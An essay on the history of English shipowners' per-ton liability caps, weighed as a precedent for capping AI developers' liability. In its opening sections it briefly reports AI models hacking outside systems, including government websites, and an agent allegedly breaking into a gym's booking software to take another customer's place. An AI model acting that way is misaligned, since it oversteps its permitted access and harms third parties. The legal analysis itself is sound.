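# Shipowners' per-ton liability caps as a precedent for capping liability for AI systems

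## Liability for lost cargo, and four ways a law can limit it

Limitation of liability is a rule that leaves a defendant liable for harm but caps the total it must pay for one event. The best-known example comes from shipping. English statutes have capped shipowners' liability since 1734, and in 1862 Parliament set the cap at a fixed sum per ton of the ship. An owner could rely on the cap only if the loss happened without the owner's "actual fault or privity", meaning without its own blameworthy act or knowledge. Airlines and nuclear operators also had statutory caps by 1979, though shipowners had theirs long before. Thomas's *British Concepts of Limitation of Liability*, published that year, therefore slightly overstated the difference when it described the rule as setting shipping apart from all other branches of industry and commerce.

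The ton in these statutes measures the ship's registered size, not its cargo or the harm done. A limit of "so many pounds per ton" was therefore never a price for each ton of lost goods, though it can sound like one. Any comparison with AI has to start from this distinction.

It is now a practical question whether a similar ceiling or fault condition would suit companies that build and use AI. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI would be safest if its makers were "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Much of the worry concerns agents, AI systems that act by themselves on websites and in computer networks. By the time of a Senate hearing that month, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models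 hacked outside systems, including government websites. Senator Josh Hawley's examples of what could come next include an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

Courts have few precedents on who pays for damage caused by AI systems or how careful a company has to be, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Members of Congress have proposed competing bills on when a developer becomes liable. Whether to cap the amount owed is a separate choice, and laws have limited shipowners' liability for nearly three centuries.

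### The parties to a sea carriage

A merchant who sends goods by sea pays a shipowner a price, called freight, to carry them. A document called a bill of lading usually sets out the terms. The shipowner is typically a company or a group of investors on land. It hires a crew and a captain, whom the statutes call the master, and they may have charge of the goods for weeks while the owner is far away.

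Merchants and shipowners are usually both insured. The merchant's cargo insurer pays for lost goods and may then sue the shipowner in the merchant's place. The shipowner's liability insurer is most often a P&I club, a mutual association in which shipowners insure one another against claims by third parties. So a rule for dividing losses between merchants and shipowners often divides them between their insurers, and affects merchants and shipowners through their premiums.

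When a merchant loses cargo to carelessness or theft, someone on board is usually at fault, and the shipowner is liable for what that person did. Under this rule, called vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the employer chooses the employees, directs them and profits from their work. It also matters that a sailor could never pay for a ship's cargo and that the merchant had no say in who sailed.

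The rule could be harsh on shipowners. According to Thomas, one was held liable in 1733 for bullion that the ship's master had taken on board in Portugal and then stolen. London shipowners complained to Parliament that they were "exposed to ruin" through no fault of their own, and Parliament passed the first statute limiting their liability in 1734.

A shipowner's liability can depend on whose fault a rule counts. In a modern dispute, the chief engineer of the *Lady M* set fire to the engine control room, and the cargo owners claimed against the shipowner. According to the CML CMI Database, the court held that the engineer acted as the shipowner's servant even while starting the fire, because the shipowner had put him on board to manage the engines. The shipowner therefore could not use one of the exemptions in the Hague Rules, an international code for contracts of sea carriage. But the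 court also reasoned that other exemptions in the code could cover a peril that a crew member causes by deliberate wrongdoing against the owner.

### Four devices

A legislature that finds full liability too heavy has at least four ways to reduce it. People often confuse them, and the headings in the statutes can add to the confusion. Section 502 of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1894* is headed "Limitation of shipowner's liability", but under it the owner owes nothing. The corresponding section of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* is headed "Exclusion of liability".

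Both sections contain an exemption, meaning that the defendant owes nothing for a loss that comes about in a stated way. The 1894 Act had two exemptions, one for fire on board and one for theft of gold, watches, jewels and similar valuables if the shipper had not declared their nature and value in writing. A merchant who declared its diamonds could still claim for their theft, so the second exemption also gave merchants a reason to tell the carrier what was in the box.

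A ceiling, or cap, is limitation of liability in the strict sense. The defendant remains liable, but only up to a set total for the event. The 1894 Act set that total for lost or damaged goods at £8 "for each ton of their ship's tonnage". If there are several claimants, they share this sum, the limitation fund, in proportion to their claims. Parliament treated ceilings and exemptions as different privileges. In 1862, as Thomas notes, it gave foreign ships the ceiling but not the exemptions.

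A law can also limit liability by setting a fault threshold, the degree of fault at which a defendant becomes liable or loses a protection. Ordinary negligence law has a threshold for becoming liable, since a person who took reasonable care owes nothing. "Actual fault or privity" is a threshold for losing a protection. According to a commentary on i-law, a legal database, a shipowner lost the right to limit liability only through personal fault, not through the crew's negligence.

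The last device takes a type of harm out of the reckoning, whatever caused it. The main example is pure economic loss, which is money lost by someone who suffered no injury and no damage to property. English and American courts refuse most negligence claims for it. If an AI agent shut down a bank, as in Hawley's example, customers who missed a payment because they could not reach their money would have a loss of this kind. An exclusion depends on what the claimant lost, an exemption on how the loss came about. (The exemption for undeclared jewels straddles the line, because it requires both a theft and a certain kind of goods.)

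### One cargo under each rule

Suppose a ship of 2,500 tons carries cotton for a single merchant. A deckhand carelessly drops a lamp in the hold, and the fire destroys the whole cargo. The merchant loses cotton with a market price of £40,000 and £10,000 of profit on a resale already agreed, for a total of £50,000. Suppose too that the law would ordinarily let the merchant recover both sums. The shipowner was ashore and did nothing wrong, but is liable for the deckhand's carelessness. The table treats each rule as the only one in force.

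| Rule in force | Shipowner pays | Merchant bears |
|---|---|---|
| No protective rule | £50,000 | £0 |
| Exemption for fire | £0 | £50,000 |
| Ceiling of £8 per ton of ship | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Fault threshold: owner liable only for its own fault | £0 | £50,000 |
| Exclusion of lost profit | £40,000 | £10,000 |

If the merchant has insured the cotton, its insurer takes over most or all of the right-hand column.

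The exemption and the fault threshold can each reduce the shipowner's liability to zero, but the exemption depends on what caused the loss, while the threshold depends on whether the owner was at fault. If the deckhand had left a hatch open and seawater had ruined the cotton, an exemption for fire would not have protected the owner, but the threshold still would have. If instead the owner had known that the crew worked with open lamps beside the cotton and had let them continue, the threshold would not have protected the owner, who would have owed £50,000.

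The ceiling differs from the other limits when the size of the loss changes. It has no effect on a £15,000 cargo, because the owner would owe less than £20,000 anyway. For a £500,000 cargo in the same ship, the owner still pays £20,000, or 4% of the loss. If two merchants had each lost £50,000 in the fire, they would have received £10,000 each. Under an exclusion of lost profit, by contrast, the owner owes ten times as much when the cotton is worth ten times as much. This difference is what matters for very large harms, because under a ceiling a catastrophe costs the defendant no more than a moderately bad accident.

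Real statutes combine these devices. Under the 1894 Act, the blameless owner of the burning ship would have paid nothing, because the Act exempted it from liability for fire damage and the ceiling was not needed. The owner would have paid £20,000 for the seawater damage. An owner personally at fault would have had neither the exemption nor the ceiling, because both applied only to losses that occurred without the owner's "actual fault or privity".

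### The default position of AI developers and deployers

Debates on AI liability often distinguish the developer, the company that trains an AI model, from the deployer, the company or person that puts it to use, such as a hospital that uses a model to sort incoming patients. Definitions in draft laws are broader and overlap. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of a bill they introduced in 2025, applies the term "developer" to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system. Under that definition, a hospital that heavily reworked its model would be both a developer and a deployer.

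Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds two possible parties to these, the cloud provider that hosts a model and the user who gives it a task. In its example, an Australian asked his AI agent for a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took the place away from another customer.

No statute sets a general cap on what these parties owe, and ordinary negligence and product liability law apply. In negligence, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In product liability, a manufacturer is liable for defects in what it sells, and in some cases strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault. Some US states cap particular kinds of damages, such as punitive damages, but neither body of law caps the total owed for one event.

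Scholars disagree on how well this works. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the basic tools already exist, with manufacturers responsible for defects and users for careless use. Its examples, such as self-driving cars and automated medical equipment, involve a recognisable machine and often a recognisable accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less sure about general-purpose models. Harms can be hard to trace to a specific design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information on how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. A claim can still succeed despite these difficulties. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data.

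Employer's liability fits AI agents badly. When a deckhand commits a wrong, the law holds the shipowner liable for it. An AI agent is not a person who can commit a wrong, so there may be nothing for which to hold the company liable in the same way. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned, in remarks that Stanciuc quotes, that an agent might do something that would count as a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Scholars have proposed analogies to employer responsibility, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes, but a deployer is not currently liable for an AI system simply as its employer. A claimant has to show that the company was at fault or that what it sold was defective.

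The second route depends on whether a model is a product, which American courts have not settled. They have traditionally hesitated to treat software as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of a chatbot app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her claims for defective design and failure to warn go ahead. Lawyers disagree about what the order means. An article in the National Law Review says that the court found the chatbot to be a product for the purposes of those claims, because they concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* treats the question as still open. The case settled before the court reached the merits, so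 even if the National Law Review article is right, the court ruled only on what a plaintiff may plead.

OpenAI now disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Its filings in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against it in February 2026, describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". It has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 university shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept this argument, plaintiffs will mostly have to prove negligence. They may have to do so anyway. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. By contrast, a European Union directive due in December 2026 makes it easier to claim for harm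 from defective commercial AI software.

Contract terms are the closest thing AI companies have to a liability cap. Developers routinely use contracts with business customers to disclaim responsibility and shift it to smaller deployers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). That document campaigns for a model law that would make such terms void. Where these terms hold, they bind only the companies that signed them. The customer who lost a place in the fitness class had no contract with the agent's developer, and neither does a hospital whose network is broken into by someone else's agent. If such a third party can establish that the developer is liable, the developer's contracts with its customers do not reduce what it owes.

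## The English statutes from 1734 to 1894

A company can cap what it owes its customers by contract, but only the law can cap what it owes strangers. Parliament gave shipowners this protection in stages. It passed the Act of 1734 in response to theft by a ship's own crew, and by 1894 the cap also covered collisions with other ships and the deaths of passengers. Parliament also changed the cap from the value of the ship to a fixed sum per ton.

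### Theft by the crew

The bullion case of 1733 was *Boucher v Lawson*. Thomas writes that the owner lost, but *In re Sinclair*, an 1860 decision of a federal district court in South Carolina, mentions only a suit over coin the master had embezzled. Whatever the outcome, the case alarmed London's shipowners, because a chest of gold could easily be worth more than the ship carrying it.

They told Parliament that they had never expected "any greater loss than that of the ships and freight", and that no other trading nation exposed its shipowners to more. The comparison had some merit. In *The Main v. Williams* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the leading maritime nations of Europe had firmly established limits on shipowners' liability by the end of the seventeenth century. Under a French ordinance of 1681, an owner was liable for the master's acts but could end that liability by giving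 up the ship and the freight. Rotterdam adopted a similar rule in 1721, but English common law had none.

Parliament passed the Act without a formal vote in either House, according to the reference article *Responsibility of Shipowners Act 1733*. Despite the year in its official title, the Act received royal assent in April 1734. *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (Alexander, 1912) reprints the text. If the master or sailors stole cargo without the owner's "Privity and Knowledge", the owner owed no more than the value of the ship, its equipment and the full freight for the voyage. Unlike the French owner, who handed over the ship itself, the English owner paid its value in money.

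The same sentence of the Act also capped liability for any other "Act, Matter or Thing" that the master or crew did without the owner's privity. The scope of those words is unclear. Thomas describes the Act as covering theft, and a judge applying it fifty years later thought Parliament meant to protect owners against "all treachery in the master or mariners". This suggests that the words covered dishonesty but probably not ordinary carelessness.

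The rule for sharing the money also dates from 1734. If the ship and freight were worth less than the total losses, the cargo owners were paid in proportion to what each had lost. Suppose a ship worth £3,000 was earning £500 in freight when its master stole £5,000 from one merchant and £2,000 from another. The shipowner owed £3,500, or half the total loss, so the merchants received £2,500 and £1,000.

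Either side could ask a court of equity to establish the losses and the value of the ship and to divide the money. Alexander shows that a shipowner who sued this way had to offer to pay that value and swear that it was not colluding with any of the defendants. The oath makes sense because the money was divided in proportion to losses, so a friendly claimant with an inflated loss would have taken money from the real victims. The thieves themselves got no protection. Alexander also prints a clause that left the master and sailors liable in full, though that may have been worth little to a merchant.

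### Robbery and fire

The narrow scope of the 1734 Act became clear in *Sutton v Mitchell* (1785). A gang boarded a ship moored in the Thames at night and plundered it. One of the sailors had given them information and later took a share. Thomas explains that the owner could limit its liability only because that sailor was involved. If the robbers had acted without help from the crew, the owner would have owed the full loss, since the Act did not mention outside thieves.

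One of the judges, Buller, gave a reason for the Act that makes this result less absurd. According to *In re Sinclair*, he said that an owner should answer for the crew as far as it had trusted them, and it had trusted them with the ship and the freight. On this view, the cap matched the value of the ship and freight regardless of the merchant's loss, and it did not limit the owner's liability for thefts by robbers it had never trusted with anything.

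Shipowners petitioned again, and in 1786 Parliament extended the cap to all robberies, whether or not the crew took part. The same Act freed owners from all liability for goods lost in a fire on board. The reference article *Merchant Shipping Act 1786* links this exemption to *Forward v Pittard*, another 1785 case, in which a court held a carrier liable for a fire. The Act also added the exemption for undeclared gold and jewels.

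Thomas's account of the 1786 change, that it closed a gap for robbery by outsiders, fits *Sutton v Mitchell* better than the account in i-law's practitioners' guide, *Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims*. The guide describes the change as an extension to any act of the master or crew without the owner's privity, but the 1734 Act already contained general words to that effect.

### Collisions, deaths and injuries

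Until 1813, the cap reduced only what shipowners owed to merchants who had put goods on their ships. These merchants had chosen to deal with the shipowner and could insure the cargo or send it by another vessel. The Act of 1813 extended the cap to collisions, so it also reduced what an owner owed to people on other ships, who had no agreement with the owner and no say in how the owner's ship was run.

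Earlier Acts had protected owners against losses that occurred without their "privity or knowledge". The 1813 Act changed this to "fault or privity" and covered the crew's neglect and omissions as well as their acts. The judge in *In re Sinclair* thought the new protection much more comprehensive. It had to be broader to help with collisions, which usually result from bad navigation and seldom from treachery.

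The cap was still the value of the ship and its freight, and the Act applied only to registered British seagoing ships. According to Thomas, the Act also provided a separate fund for each incident if a ship caused more than one loss on a voyage. *In re Sinclair* attributes that rule to the Act of 1854 instead, but on either account it was in place by then.

Lord Campbell's Act of 1846 allowed the relatives of someone killed through another's fault to sue for damages, so a shipowner could face claims from the families of everyone who died in a wreck. Parliament brought these claims under the cap in the 1854 Act, but set a minimum. In cases of death or injury, the ship and freight counted as worth at least £15 per registered ton, even if their actual value was lower.

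This is how tonnage entered the calculation, and at that point it helped the victims by raising the limit. If an old ship of 1,000 tons was worth £2,000 with its freight, the owner's liability was capped at £2,000 for a lost cargo but at £15,000 if passengers drowned.

Shipowners were not satisfied. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, reports petitions from Bristol and Southampton in 1857 complaining that an owner faced two legal actions for every passenger. Under a special procedure for deaths at sea, the Board of Trade, the department in charge of merchant shipping, could claim up to £30 for each victim on behalf of families too poor to sue separately. Relatives who thought this too little could still go to court. The petitioners also complained that American competitors escaped such liability, and that owners found it hard to insure because the law did not define how much they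 might owe.

The government replied that shipowners were already better off than railway companies, which had no cap. It declined to change the law that year.

### Why Parliament gave up the ship's value

Under a cap based on value, an owner who spent money on a stronger hull or better equipment raised his potential liability along with the ship's price. This defect had little to do with how generous the cap was. Suppose two ships of 1,000 tons, one sound and worth £20,000, the other rotten and worth £4,000, each sink a vessel worth £20,000 through carelessness. Leaving freight aside, the owner of the sound ship owes £20,000 and the owner of the rotten one owes £4,000.

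A parliamentary committee objected in 1860 that the law inflicted "a heavier punishment upon the owner of the vessel best adapted" for the safety of passengers. It recommended valuing every ship at a fixed £15 per ton and leaving out freight. Thomas likewise explains the change that followed in 1862 by saying that Parliament had not meant to encourage owners to run inferior ships.

According to Hansard, Thomas Milner Gibson, the minister who took the bill through the Commons, raised a related worry in May 1862 that an old ship of little value could do great damage and still belong to a rich owner or company. Under the old rule, the victims could recover no more than the value of the ship, however much else the owner had.

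There was probably also a practical reason for using tonnage. The Supreme Court suggested in *The Main v. Williams* that courts had found it hard to decide when to value a ship. A collision can wreck a valuable ship within minutes. The 1854 Act used the value at the time of the loss, but *In re Sinclair* cites an American judge who used the value when the claimants sued, so an owner whose ship had sunk owed nothing. Tonnage avoids this problem because it is the same before and after the accident.

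The 1862 Act set the limit at £15 per ton where people had died or been injured and £8 per ton for property alone. The property limit for each of the two ships in the example became £8,000. This doubled what the owner of the rotten ship owed and cut what the owner of the sound ship owed by more than half.

Thomas calls these rates a rough average value for all ships, but that description is doubtful for the £8 rate, at least for steamers. The committee had proposed £15 throughout, and Gibson himself lowered the figure for property. He asked the Commons whether anyone supposed that a steamer was worth no more than £8 a ton. The per-ton cap therefore began as a stand-in for the ship's value, but Parliament knowingly set it below that value for the most expensive ships.

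Much of the debate was about which ton to use. A steamer's registered tonnage left out the engine room, while its gross tonnage included it. Gibson wanted gross tonnage for steamers. Sir Hugh Cairns, who led the opposition to this part of the clause, wanted registered tonnage. Several members warned that Gibson's version would encourage small engines, because an owner who installed a more powerful engine in a larger engine room would have a higher liability limit. One member cited the wreck of the *Royal Charter* as proof of the danger of too little engine power. Much the same objection had discredited the ship's value as the basis for the limit.

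Gibson answered with the example of a tug of 70 gross tons, which might have only 20 registered tons because it is nearly all engine. If it ran down a ship carrying valuable silk, the tug's owner would owe at most £560 by gross tonnage and £160 by registered tonnage. He also gave figures for a large steamer, the *Scotia*, whose owner could owe more than £100,000 under the existing law. Gibson's clause would reduce this to £56,000, and Cairns's amendment to £30,000.

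The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, supported the clause but disliked its principle. He told the Commons that liability should follow "the value of the damage done" rather than the quality or value of the thing that caused it. He said the clause's fault, if it had one, was that it was already too lenient on steamships. Members voted 103 to 90 to keep gross tonnage as the measure for steamers. They then rejected a proposal to also cap damages for each passenger, at £100 in first class, £80 in second and £50 in third. Gibson preferred to let juries decide the value of a life.

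### The 1894 Act

The *Merchant Shipping Act 1894* restated these rules in a single part, which remained the core of English law on the subject for most of the next century. Its exemptions for fire and undeclared valuables, in section 502, protect only the owners of British seagoing ships.

Section 503 contains the ceilings, which are open to foreign ships too. It applies to four kinds of harm:

- death of or injury to anyone carried in the ship;
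- loss of or damage to goods or other things on board the ship;
- death of or injury to anyone carried in another vessel, through improper navigation of the ship;
- loss of or damage to another vessel or the things on board it, through improper navigation of the ship.

If the harm occurred without the owners' actual fault or privity, they owe at most £15 per ton for death and injury, "either alone or together with" damage to property. For property damage they owe at most £8 per ton, whether or not anyone also died. The £8 is part of the £15, so an owner's total liability is capped at £15 per ton rather than £23.

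The Act counts steamships at their gross tonnage, with no deduction for the engine room, and sailing ships at their registered tonnage. It leaves out certified crew quarters for both, so an owner does not raise its liability limit by giving sailors more space. If nobody can measure a foreign ship by British rules, an official estimates what its tonnage would have been.

Under section 503(3), owners are liable for losses on "distinct occasions" as if no other loss had occurred, so each occasion has its own cap. If a ship damages one vessel on Monday and another on Thursday, the owner cannot make the two sets of victims share one fund. The Act does not define an occasion, so parties can dispute whether two collisions caused by one mistake count as one occasion or two.

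Section 504 lets an owner who faces or expects several claims apply to a single court, which in England is the High Court. That court may determine the owner's total liability and divide the sum proportionally among the claimants. It may also halt proceedings about the same matter in other courts, require security from the owner and exclude claimants who come forward too late. Without these powers the cap would be hard to enforce, because claimants could sue in different places and the quickest might take everything.

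The Act also settled that an owner could insure against what it still had to pay. Under section 506, a policy covering these events "shall not be invalid by reason of the nature of the risk", as long as the events happen without the owner's actual fault or privity. With a fixed rate per ton, an owner could calculate before a voyage the most it would owe for any one accident and buy cover for that amount, which the petitioners of 1857 had complained they could not do.

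Some liabilities stayed outside the cap. Under section 508, a captain who owned a share in the ship remained fully liable for his own conduct as captain. Section 503 also left out harm on land. According to Hansard, a speaker introducing a later bill found it odd that the law capped liability for damage to property at sea but not for damage to piers, docks and canals. A steamer that wrecked a pier could cost its owner far more than one that sank another ship, even if the crew had made the same mistake.

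### Sharing out the fund

Suppose a 5,000-ton steamship collides with another ship because its captain was careless, and the owner is not personally at fault. The owner's liability for property is capped at £8 per ton, or £40,000. The claims total £100,000, with £60,000 for cargo on the steamship, £30,000 for the other ship and £10,000 for that ship's cargo. Each claimant therefore receives 40% of its loss.

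If people also die, the limit on total liability rises to 5,000 × £15 = £75,000. Suppose their families claim £95,000, bringing total claims to £195,000. The wording of the Act does not settle how to divide the £75,000 between the families and the property owners. In 1862 a member named Craufurd complained that the clause did not apportion the £15 and predicted "disputes and difficulties".

In practice, the £15 was split into £7 and £8. The £7 was for life claims alone. If it did not cover them in full, the unpaid remainder shared the £8 with the property claims, in proportion to size. *The "Theems"* (1938), in Lloyd's Law Reports, shows an owner following this split. The steamship *Theems* had sunk a trawler, and seven of the trawler's crew had died. The steamship's owners offered to pay £8 per ton into court and to give security for another £7 per ton for the life claims. The reported dispute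 was about interest, which the owners offered at 4% and the trawler's side wanted at 5%.

For the 5,000-ton ship, the families first receive £35,000 from the £7 part, which leaves £60,000 of their claims unpaid. That £60,000 and the £100,000 of property claims then share the remaining £40,000, which is enough to pay a quarter of each. The families get another £15,000 and the property owners get £25,000.

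| Claimant | Claim | Paid if nobody dies | Paid if people also die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of cargo on the steamship | £60,000 | £24,000 | £15,000 |
| Owner of the other ship | £30,000 | £12,000 | £7,500 |
| Owners of the other ship's cargo | £10,000 | £4,000 | £2,500 |
| Families of the dead | £95,000 | none | £50,000 |
| Total paid by the steamship's owner | | £40,000 | £75,000 |

Life claims thus ranked ahead of property claims for nearly half the money and equally with them for the rest. The families recover about 53% of their claims and the property owners 25%. If everyone had shared a single fund of £75,000, each would have recovered about 38%. The families are still left with £45,000 unpaid, and the property owners receive £15,000 less than they would have without the deaths.

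If the families' claims came to only £20,000 instead, the £7 part would pay them in full and leave £15,000. Property owners could not claim that remainder, because their own ceiling was £8 per ton. They would recover 40%, the same as if nobody had died, and the shipowner would pay £60,000 in total.

English law divided the fund among claimants in proportion to their losses. *Law of Tug and Tow and Offshore Contracts*, on i-law, notes that some other countries ranked claimants in order of priority. Under the English method, a claimant's payment depended on how many others claimed and how much they had lost, and even the shipowner might ask for a share. In a Scottish case from the 1870s, available on BAILII, a ship of about 365 tons had collided with the *Aurora*. At £8 per ton, the fund was £2,921 12s. The owners of the *Aurora*'s cargo claimed about £2,420, which the fund would have covered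 if they had been the only claimants. But the shipowners also claimed against their own fund, presumably for what they had already paid to other victims.

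## What a ton measures and how it relates to the loss

The limitation fund in the *Aurora* case depended only on the tonnage of the ship at fault and the £8 rate. If the *Aurora*'s cargo had been worth ten times as much, the fund would have been the same size.

### Gross tonnage

A ton in this sense is a unit of space. Under the Victorian rules it was 100 cubic feet of a ship's interior, roughly a cube with sides of 1.4 metres. The modern method comes from an international convention of 1969, which the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* adopts for calculating the cap. A surveyor adds up the volume of the ship's enclosed spaces in cubic metres, V, and applies a formula:

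gross tonnage = V × (0.2 + 0.02 × log₁₀ V)

A ship with 27,700 cubic metres of enclosed space has a gross tonnage of about 8,000, whether it is empty or full of copper.

Gross tonnage suited lawmakers mainly because it fixes the cap before any accident. It also appears in the ship's registration documents, so claimants, insurers and courts can look it up. Before the First World War, a committee of maritime lawyers compared the English cap with the continental ones, which depended on the ship's value after the accident. Boal's *Efforts to Achieve International Uniformity of Law* reprints the committee's conclusion that English law fixed a lump sum, due "whatever may be the fate of the ship".

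Tonnage is also hard to manipulate. An owner can argue that a ship is worth little, but cannot shrink its hull without losing room for cargo. Anyone designing a cap on AI liability would want a measure with the same advantages.

The 1862 debate over engine rooms showed that rules about which spaces count toward a ship's tonnage can influence how owners build ships. These rules can also change the cap on what owners owe, even when the ship stays the same. In *LLMC 1996*, Gaskell (2022) recalls comparing ships' tonnages under the older rules and under the 1969 convention. The newer method usually gave a higher figure, which raised the cap without any change in the rate per ton.

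The link with the owner's investment was weaker still. Gaskell suggests that £8 was the average value per ton of a general cargo ship in 1862 and £15 that of a passenger ship. This could explain why Gibson thought £8 too low for a steamer, since most cargo ships then were sailing ships. But the rates stayed the same while ships changed. By Gaskell's estimate, the English cap for the *Titanic* in 1912 would have been about £550,000, little more than a third of the ship's value of £1.5 million. Two years later, the cap for the collier *Storstad* was about 400,000 Canadian dollars, more than twice the 175,000 the ship fetched when a court sold it after a collision. The ship had probably been worth more than it fetched in a forced sale, but perhaps not as much as the cap.

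Gaskell concludes that after 1862 the cap was no longer connected to the value of ships. Governments now negotiate the limits largely on political and economic grounds.

### The limits in force today

The current rules come from the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims of 1976, as amended by a Protocol of 1996. *50th Anniversary of the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims* (Martinez Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 66 states with about 70% of the world's tonnage are parties to the Protocol. The Convention sets its limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. One SDR has been worth roughly $1.30 to $1.45 in recent years.

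One limit applies to claims for death and injury, and another to all other claims, such as those for damaged cargo, ships and harbours. The present limits took effect on 8 June 2015, according to *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)*, a summary by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping.

| Part of the ship's gross tonnage | Death and injury (SDR) | Other claims (SDR) |
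|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 tons, as a flat sum | 3,020,000 | 1,510,000 |
| Each ton from 2,001 to 30,000 | 1,208 | 604 |
| Each ton from 30,001 to 70,000 | 906 | 453 |
| Each ton above 70,000 | 604 | 302 |

An owner pays the flat sum plus the rate for each further ton. For a ship of 8,000 gross tons, which has 6,000 tons above the first 2,000, the limits are:

- death and injury: 3,020,000 + (6,000 × 1,208) = 10,268,000 SDR
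- other claims: 1,510,000 + (6,000 × 604) = 5,134,000 SDR

The two limits are separate, unlike the £8 and £15 of the 1894 Act, so if this ship causes both kinds of harm on one distinct occasion, its owner can owe up to 15,402,000 SDR. As before, life claims that exceed their own limit also share in the property fund.

The rate per ton falls as ships get bigger. For property, the cap is about 3,020 SDR per ton for a 500-ton ship, 642 for the 8,000-ton ship and 456 for a 100,000-ton ship. Martinez Gutierrez considers this scale fairer than a single rate because it spares large ships a disproportionate burden, although he accepts that they are more likely to cause substantial damage. If the cap were meant to follow the likely harm, that would be a reason not to give them a lower rate.

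The flat limit for the smallest ships brings the cap closer to the harm they can cause, as in Gibson's example of the tug that runs down a ship full of silk. In the United Kingdom today, the property limit for any ship under 300 tons is 500,000 SDR, which would be more than 7,000 SDR per ton for his 70-ton tug.

For passengers, the Convention abandons the ton altogether. It sets the limit for their deaths and injuries at 175,000 SDR times the number of passengers the ship's certificate allows. A ferry with a certificate for 500 people has a limit of 87.5 million SDR, whatever its tonnage. That number is also on record before the accident, and it says much more about how many people the ferry could harm. (The United Kingdom does not apply this limit to seagoing ships, because it leaves their passengers' claims to a separate convention.)

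### Gold in a small box

A per-ton cap makes some sense for cargo losses. A bigger ship has a bigger hold, so it can usually lose more cargo, and its cap is higher too. The space on board also limits how much cargo one accident can destroy.

A ship's tonnage does not limit the value of its cargo. The 1894 Act capped the liability of a 1,000-ton ship's owner for property claims at £8,000. A hold full of coal might have been worth less than that, while £8,000 of gold, at the nineteenth-century price of about £4 5s. an ounce, would have filled about three litres.

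Section 502 of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1894* dealt with such goods by exempting shipowners from liability for undeclared valuables. The exemption covered robbery, embezzlement and hiding the goods, but not accidents. If careless navigation sank a ship carrying a box of undeclared diamonds, the merchant could still claim, subject to the ordinary cap.

The Act gives no reason for the rule, but a similar rule for carriers on land suggests one. Under the *Carriers Act, 1830*, stagecoach owners and other land carriers were not liable for lost jewellery, coin, watches and similar articles worth more than £10 unless the sender had declared them and accepted a higher charge. The 1830 Act describes the extra charge as compensation for "the greater risk and care" that valuables required. A carrier who charges by size or weight receives very little for a small box of diamonds, and unless the sender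 discloses the contents, the carrier does not know to charge more or lock the box away.

Under the shipping statute, however, declaring the gold did not raise the cap. If the crew of the 1,000-ton ship stole £50,000 of declared gold, a blameless owner still owed no more than £8,000.

### Limits that follow the cargo

Modern law also has limits that depend on the goods. The Hague-Visby Rules of 1968, a revision of the Hague Rules, set these limits and apply in the United Kingdom under the *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971*. The carrier owes at most 666.67 SDR per package or unit, or 2 SDR per kilogram of gross weight, whichever is higher. The weight figure is higher for packages heavier than about 333 kilograms.

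A shipper can avoid both figures by declaring the nature and value of the goods before shipment and having them entered in the bill of lading. The declaration is evidence of the value, but the carrier can dispute it. A shipper who knowingly misstates the nature or value in the bill gets nothing. The parties may also agree on a higher limit, but not a lower one.

Shipping containers made it harder to decide what counts as a package. Under the Rules, each package inside a container counts separately if the bill of lading lists how many there are; otherwise the whole container counts as one package.

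Suppose the 8,000-ton ship carries a container with 400 cartons of camera lenses. Each carton weighs 25 kilograms and would be worth 3,000 SDR at the destination, so the shipment weighs 10,000 kilograms and would be worth 1.2 million SDR. The crew stows the container badly and the lenses are ruined. The table shows each limit applied separately.

| Rule | Most the shipowner owes for the lenses (SDR) |
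|---|---|
| Hague-Visby, bill lists 400 cartons | 266,668 |
| Hague-Visby, bill lists only one container | 20,000 |
| Hague-Visby, bill states the true value | 1,200,000 |
| Per-ton cap, no other claims | 1,200,000 |
| Per-ton cap, property claims of 20 million SDR in total | 308,040 |

When the bill of lading lists the cartons, the package limit is 400 × 666.67 SDR, or about 267,000 SDR. When it lists only a container, the limit for one package is 666.67 SDR, so the higher weight limit of 10,000 × 2 SDR, or 20,000 SDR, applies instead. Neither limit depends on other merchants' losses. Under the per-ton cap, the value of the lenses determines only the size of the merchant's claim, and the payout also depends on the other claims. If the lenses are the only loss, the merchant recovers the full 1.2 million SDR, because that is well below the cap of 5,134,000 SDR. If the ship sinks and property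 claims reach 20 million SDR, each claimant receives about 26% of their loss.

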